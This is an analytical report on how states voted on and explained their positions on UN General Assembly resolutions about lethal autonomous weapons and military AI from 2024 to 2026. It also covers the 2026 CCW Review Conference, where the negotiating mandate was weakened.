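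Operative paragraph 12 placed autonomous weapons on the General Assembly's agenda for 2025. The committee voted to keep it by 144 votes to 2 (Belarus and Russia), with 9 abstentions. The paragraph did not affect the content of any future rules, but it ensured that Austria could introduce a new draft a year later.

### The reply from treaty supporters

Human Rights Watch took the 166 plenary votes for L.77 as a sign of the urgent need to open negotiations. That goes further than the text they approved, which only noted the Secretary-General's calls. The campaigners' case for urgency is stronger when it is based on the weapons themselves rather than on the vote. Stop Killer Robots told the committee in 2025 that the need for "legal red lines" had never been greater, and quoted Guterres's warning to the Security Council that humans must keep authority over life-and-death decisions.

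Acheson, writing for Reaching Critical Will, also criticised Russia's legal argument, contrasting it with Russia's position on weapons in space. In a dispute over weapons of mass destruction in outer space at the same session, Russia had called it unacceptable to suggest that states would "limit themselves to reaffirming already existing international legal norms". Acheson wrote that in the CCW, however, Russia had for years declared existing law sufficient on cluster munitions, incendiary weapons, some mines and autonomous weapons. On the day of the L.77 vote, Russia was also promoting a draft that urged early work on a treaty against placing weapons in space.

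Russia's two positions can be reconciled. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but not conventional weapons, so Russia could point to a specific gap there, whereas IHL covers every weapon used in war. But Russia would also have to show that IHL has no comparable gap for autonomous weapons, and it did not try to do so in its explanation of vote.

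### The 2025 resolution

Austria and 30 co-sponsors submitted a new draft resolution, A/C.1/80/L.41, in 2025. The First Committee adopted it on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The plenary adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly voting record.

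The new text was weaker in some places and stronger in others. It encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not provide for another round of consultations. It described the Secretary-General as calling on states to start negotiations, whereas L.77 had referred to concluding them. This change was an implicit admission that the 2026 target was slipping. The new text also quoted his remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction".

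L.41 asked the CCW's parties, in its operative part, to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", whereas L.77 had mentioned a treaty only in its preamble. The sponsors also dropped international criminal law from the list of applicable law but kept human rights law, as the opening of the UN General Assembly text shows. Dropping criminal law met half of India's objection to the second preambular paragraph.

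After these changes, five fewer states voted in favour in committee than had supported L.77. Eight fewer states voted overall, so the share in favour rose slightly, from 91 to 92 per cent. Abstentions fell from 13 to 8, and votes against rose from 3 to 5.

The United States was probably among the five opponents. At the same session it voted against a resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US warning against a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralised control. That reasoning would also count against a treaty on autonomous weapons.

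In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE in Geneva that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its "rolling text", a working draft of possible rules. Stop Killer Robots said the discussions had produced common ground on the two-tier approach and on many elements of meaningful human control. Weeks later, 156 states voted for L.41, but 42 is the better measure of how many governments would then commit to negotiating on that draft.

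### The failure to agree on negotiations in 2026

The GGE's last session under that mandate ran from 31 August to 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining these weapons, and called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement.

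In autumn 2026 the First Committee voted on autonomous weapons for the fourth year running. Support recovered to 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had the power to start negotiations. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of such an instrument by the middle of the week, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

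Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives the fullest account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. It shows how the majority gave up its demands one at a time in search of consensus.

| Stage | What the draft asked the parties to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets, beside weaker alternatives |
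| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia's position had barely changed since 2024. The mandate no longer contained the two-tier approach or the wording that expressed it.

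It is less clear how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold says it gradually weakened the text together with Russia, but attributes the last objections to Russia alone. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, also says Russian opposition weakened the outcome, and lists the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

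The 2023 mandate was to formulate *elements* of an instrument. The parties must now elaborate the instrument itself, and they have two years to develop new rules. A diplomat at the talks told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility". Deen's headline, which calls the result a dead end, is therefore a little too bleak. But the parties have not agreed that the instrument will be binding, and any one of them can still block it.

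Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now work outside the CCW. Willing states did this when they negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions without waiting for consensus in the CCW. Russia joined neither treaty, and in November 2024 it cast the only vote against the First Committee's resolution on each.

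## How did states explain their votes on military AI?

Draft resolution L.43 did not call for a treaty and left autonomous weapons to the talks in Geneva, so its critics had less to oppose than in L.77. Their objections mostly concerned the word "responsible" and the place of human rights law in war. Israel and Argentina objected only to the report the draft requested from the Secretary-General. A year later the United States, which had sponsored L.43, voted against its successor.

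Reaching Critical Will lists eight states as having explained their votes on L.43. We did not find the texts of their speeches, so we inferred the reasons below from their votes on individual paragraphs. India is not on the list but published its explanation.

### From the summits to the First Committee

Armed forces use AI for much more than autonomous weapons. Software can sort surveillance footage, plan supplies or suggest targets to a commander who then decides whether to strike. L.43 covered all these uses. Its fourth preambular paragraph refers to "systems that support military operations" as well as to weapons.

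The draft grew out of two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea organised the first, in The Hague in February 2023, and the second took place in Seoul in September 2024. The United States was a leading promoter of the "responsible AI" approach, which its Defense Department had developed in a 2018 strategy and five ethical principles adopted in 2020. Under this approach, governments make political commitments to principles and safeguards. The approach competed with the Secretary-General's proposal for a treaty on autonomous weapons, although a state could support both.

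Each summit produced a non-binding declaration. China and the United States both endorsed the Hague declaration. Roughly 60 states endorsed the Seoul declaration, but China did not. Russia was not invited to the Hague summit.

The UN gave the organisers a forum that included the absent states. According to the United Nations, the Dutch representative called for a balanced and inclusive approach that covered as many positions as possible. South Korea's delegate said the sponsors wanted to bring many countries into the dialogue, and that the First Committee had a role in it. The Dutch representative also expected the Secretary-General's report to be a foundation for "further and more detailed work", which a state wary of new UN processes could take as a warning.

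L.43 does not name the summits. That was probably prudent, since five states voted against the paragraph of L.77 that acknowledged conferences outside the CCW. The nearest equivalent in L.43, PP14, acknowledges "national, regional, subregional and global efforts". No state voted against PP14, and ten abstained.

### How the critics voted

The table shows where the eight listed speakers and India withheld support, based on the roll calls in the United Nations report on the session. They supported every other contested paragraph.

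| State | Voted against | Abstained on | Whole draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | PP2, PP8, PP9, OP5, OP6, OP8 | PP1, PP5, PP14, PP15, OP1, OP2, OP7 | No |
| Iran | PP2, PP9, OP5, OP6 | PP1, PP5, PP8, PP14, PP15, OP1, OP2, OP7, OP8 | Abstained |
| Algeria | None | PP1, PP2, PP8, PP9, OP1, OP5, OP6 | Yes |
| Egypt | None | PP1, PP9, OP1, OP7 | Yes |
| Cuba | None | PP1, OP1, OP5 | Yes |
| Mexico | None | PP2, PP14 | Yes |
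| India | None | PP1, OP1 | Yes |
| Argentina, Israel | OP7 | None | Yes |

States seem to have settled on these positions by the time of the committee vote. When the plenary voted on the same 13 paragraphs on 24 December, each received as many votes against as in committee, and fewer abstentions.

### The word "responsible"

Iran voted against four paragraphs, the only ones in the draft that contain the word "responsible". Russia also voted against them, and Algeria abstained.

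In PP2, "responsible application" includes AI that is "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" and that states use in compliance with international law. The other three paragraphs apply the term to safeguards (PP9), exchanges between states (OP5, 143-2-11) and help for developing countries (OP6, 143-2-10).

PP11 and OP4 cover similar ground without the word, and no state asked for a vote on either. PP11 recognises the need to narrow the AI divide between developed and developing countries, and OP4 encourages UN bodies to convene exchanges on military AI. Iran accepted PP11 but opposed the offer of help to developing countries in OP6, so it was probably objecting to the wording of the offer.

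The votes don't show what Iran and Russia disliked about the word. They may have seen it as a standard that the United States and its partners had written and would use to judge others. Russia had a similar objection to the term "responsible behaviour" in outer space. Or they may have found "trustworthy" and "human-centric" too vague to apply to a weapon or a targeting program. PP2 lists these qualities without defining them.

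Mexico's reservation looks different. It abstained on PP2 but voted for the other three paragraphs containing the word, so it did not object to the term in general. Its other abstention was on PP14, which credits states' existing strategies, principles and norms. Mexico had co-sponsored L.77 but did not sponsor L.43. It may have been reluctant to endorse a voluntary approach that other governments could offer as a substitute for binding rules.

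Cuba and Bolivia accepted the word "responsible" in PP2, PP9 and OP6 but abstained on OP5, which encourages exchanges "including within the United Nations" and so also allows for exchanges elsewhere. These abstentions are the strongest evidence in the roll calls that some states objected to meetings with limited membership, but the evidence is weak.

Russia cast the only votes against PP8 and OP8 of L.43. PP8 lists the risks of military AI, most of which also appear in two paragraphs of L.77 on which Russia abstained. The main addition in PP8 is a passage on biased data and algorithms and their effects by gender, race and age, which is probably why Russia voted against PP8 instead of abstaining. OP8 invites outside organisations to give their views for the Secretary-General's report. Russia's opposition to it is consistent with its resistance to civil society's participation in talks on space.

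### Human rights law in war

The paragraphs on international law, PP1 (141-0-14) and OP1 (142-0-15), drew the most abstentions. Both include human rights law in the law that applies to military AI, but only for matters "governed by it". Eight states that supported the draft as a whole abstained on both paragraphs: Algeria, Bhutan, Cuba, Egypt, Eritrea, Fiji, India and Mauritius.

Explaining its vote afterwards, India (2024) said that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law" in such conflict, including for military AI. It also said that human rights law falls outside the committee's subject matter.

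Of these reasons, India had given only the second in its explanation on L.77, where it could be read as a point about the committee's remit. On L.43, India took a position on the law itself. Yet it voted against the legal paragraph of L.77 and only abstained on the legal paragraphs of L.43, perhaps because L.77 also mentioned international criminal law and lacked the qualifier "governed by it".

The International Court of Justice has taken a different view. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, it held that the main treaty on civil and political rights still applies in wartime, except for rights that states may suspend in an emergency. The court looked to the law of armed conflict to decide which killings are arbitrary, so the two views may often lead to the same result on targeting. They differ more on surveillance and detention. For example, an army that runs facial recognition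 at checkpoints in occupied territory would face few privacy rules if only the law of armed conflict applied.

Governments that disagree about all this can support the same sentence because the qualifier leaves open which matters human rights law governs. India could have relied on that ambiguity but recorded its objection instead. In November 2025, it voted for the next resolution on military AI, abstained on the two legal paragraphs and repeated its earlier explanation almost word for word (India, 2025).

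The others did not necessarily share India's reasoning. Egypt and Cuba abstained on the same two paragraphs, but a state could also abstain because it found "governed by it" too weak. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, voted for both legal paragraphs and for PP15, on the Pact for the Future, but abstained on the other ten contested paragraphs and on the draft as a whole.

### The Secretary-General's report

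Israel and Argentina supported every contested paragraph except operative paragraph 7 (144-2-11), which requests the Secretary-General's report. The report was to summarise states' views and also catalogue "existing and emerging normative proposals".

Both states then voted for OP8, which adds the views of outside organisations to the report they had just opposed. They may have wanted the report to be balanced if it was going to be written. Or they may have objected less to a report than to the catalogue of proposed norms, because a UN list makes it easier to start negotiating some of them.

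Egypt also abstained on OP7, and on PP9, whose safeguards include measures on human judgment and control. That wording is much weaker than Egypt's 2023 position that no algorithm should have complete control over lethal decisions, which may be why it abstained.

Russia and Iran abstained on OP7 rather than voting against it, and no state asked for a vote on OP9, which put military AI on the agenda for 2025. Russia had voted against the equivalent paragraph of L.77. In opposing L.43, it therefore objected more to the terms of the discussion than to holding one in the UN. In a later submission to the Secretary-General for the report, Russia said it was interested in "further substantive discussion" at the relevant international venues.

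### China's support

China voted for all 13 contested paragraphs, including the four that Iran and Russia opposed. It gave no explanation of vote on L.43, but its general statement to the committee in October was consistent with these votes. *Statement by Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) supported stronger regulation of military AI and advocated "a cautious and responsible approach". It also described AI governance as human-centred, another term that appears in PP2.

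China also backed a role for the UN and opposed "exclusive groups" and technological barriers. L.43 suited China because it brought the subject to a body where every state has a vote and included a promise to share knowledge with developing countries. China had launched its own plan for AI capacity-building that autumn.

China's votes make it less likely that states opposed L.43 because the summits had limited membership. China had declined to endorse the Seoul declaration and disliked exclusive groups, yet it accepted the summits' vocabulary once the UN took up the subject. The move to the UN may even have won China's support, though it did not win over Russia or Iran.

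### States that treated the two drafts differently

Thirteen states abstained on L.77 in committee. Seven of them sponsored L.43: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine. Türkiye was an original sponsor, and the UN General Assembly record lists the rest among the 43 states that joined later. Of the other six abstainers, China, India and Israel voted for L.43, while Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained on both drafts.

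Türkiye abstained on all 19 contested paragraphs of L.77 but supported all 13 of L.43. As a sponsor of L.43, it could not explain its vote on that resolution, but differences between the texts may account for the change. L.77 set up a meeting in New York rather than Geneva and noted calls for a treaty that could restrict particular weapons, whereas L.43 did neither. Türkiye exports armed drones, so it has an interest in whether weapons are restricted. The same differences would also fit the position of Poland, which had opposed both the treaty paragraph and the New York meeting.

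A state could support L.43 and still favour a treaty. Austria, the main sponsor of L.77, also sponsored L.43, as did Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland. Pakistan, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, was another sponsor. These governments saw the drafts as complementary, a reading consistent with L.43's text, which recognised an "urgent need" to address autonomous weapons through the Geneva talks.

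Like Türkiye, the United States left no explanation of vote on L.43. It voted for every contested paragraph. Its support is unsurprising, since the draft adopted the idea of responsible AI that Washington had promoted and imposed no new obligations. The reference to human rights law was qualified, and the only follow-up was a report and another debate.

### The 2025 report and the American reversal

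The Secretary-General's report to the UN General Assembly, dated 5 June 2025, summarises states' submissions on the opportunities and challenges of military AI "without prejudice to their individual positions", so contributing did not commit a government to anything in the summary. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe it in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* as the Secretary-General's first report on the subject.

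The next resolution, drafted as A/C.1/80/L.46, went further than L.43. According to the Arms Control Association, it authorised a three-day meeting of member states in 2026 to exchange views and consider next steps. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to prepare a summary for the Assembly that autumn.

The resolution passed, with the United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voting against it. The American delegation said the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime. The United States, Burundi and Israel had all voted for L.43 a year earlier. The reversal was smaller for Israel, which had already opposed the paragraph that led to the new process.

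The American objection has some basis in the text. L.43 had asked for a report, while its successor provided for a meeting that would consider next steps. But a three-day exchange of views is far from central control of a technology. In 2024 the United States had voted for two days of talks on autonomous weapons, a subject on which it was more guarded, and had sponsored a text encouraging exchanges on military AI within the UN. Its reversal owes more to the change of government in January 2025 than to the new wording.

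The United States and Russia were on the same side of the vote but had different complaints. The United States objected to where a UN process might lead. In a June paper on how the UN should handle military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) said it attached "great importance" to international consideration of the subject and set out parameters for the dialogue.
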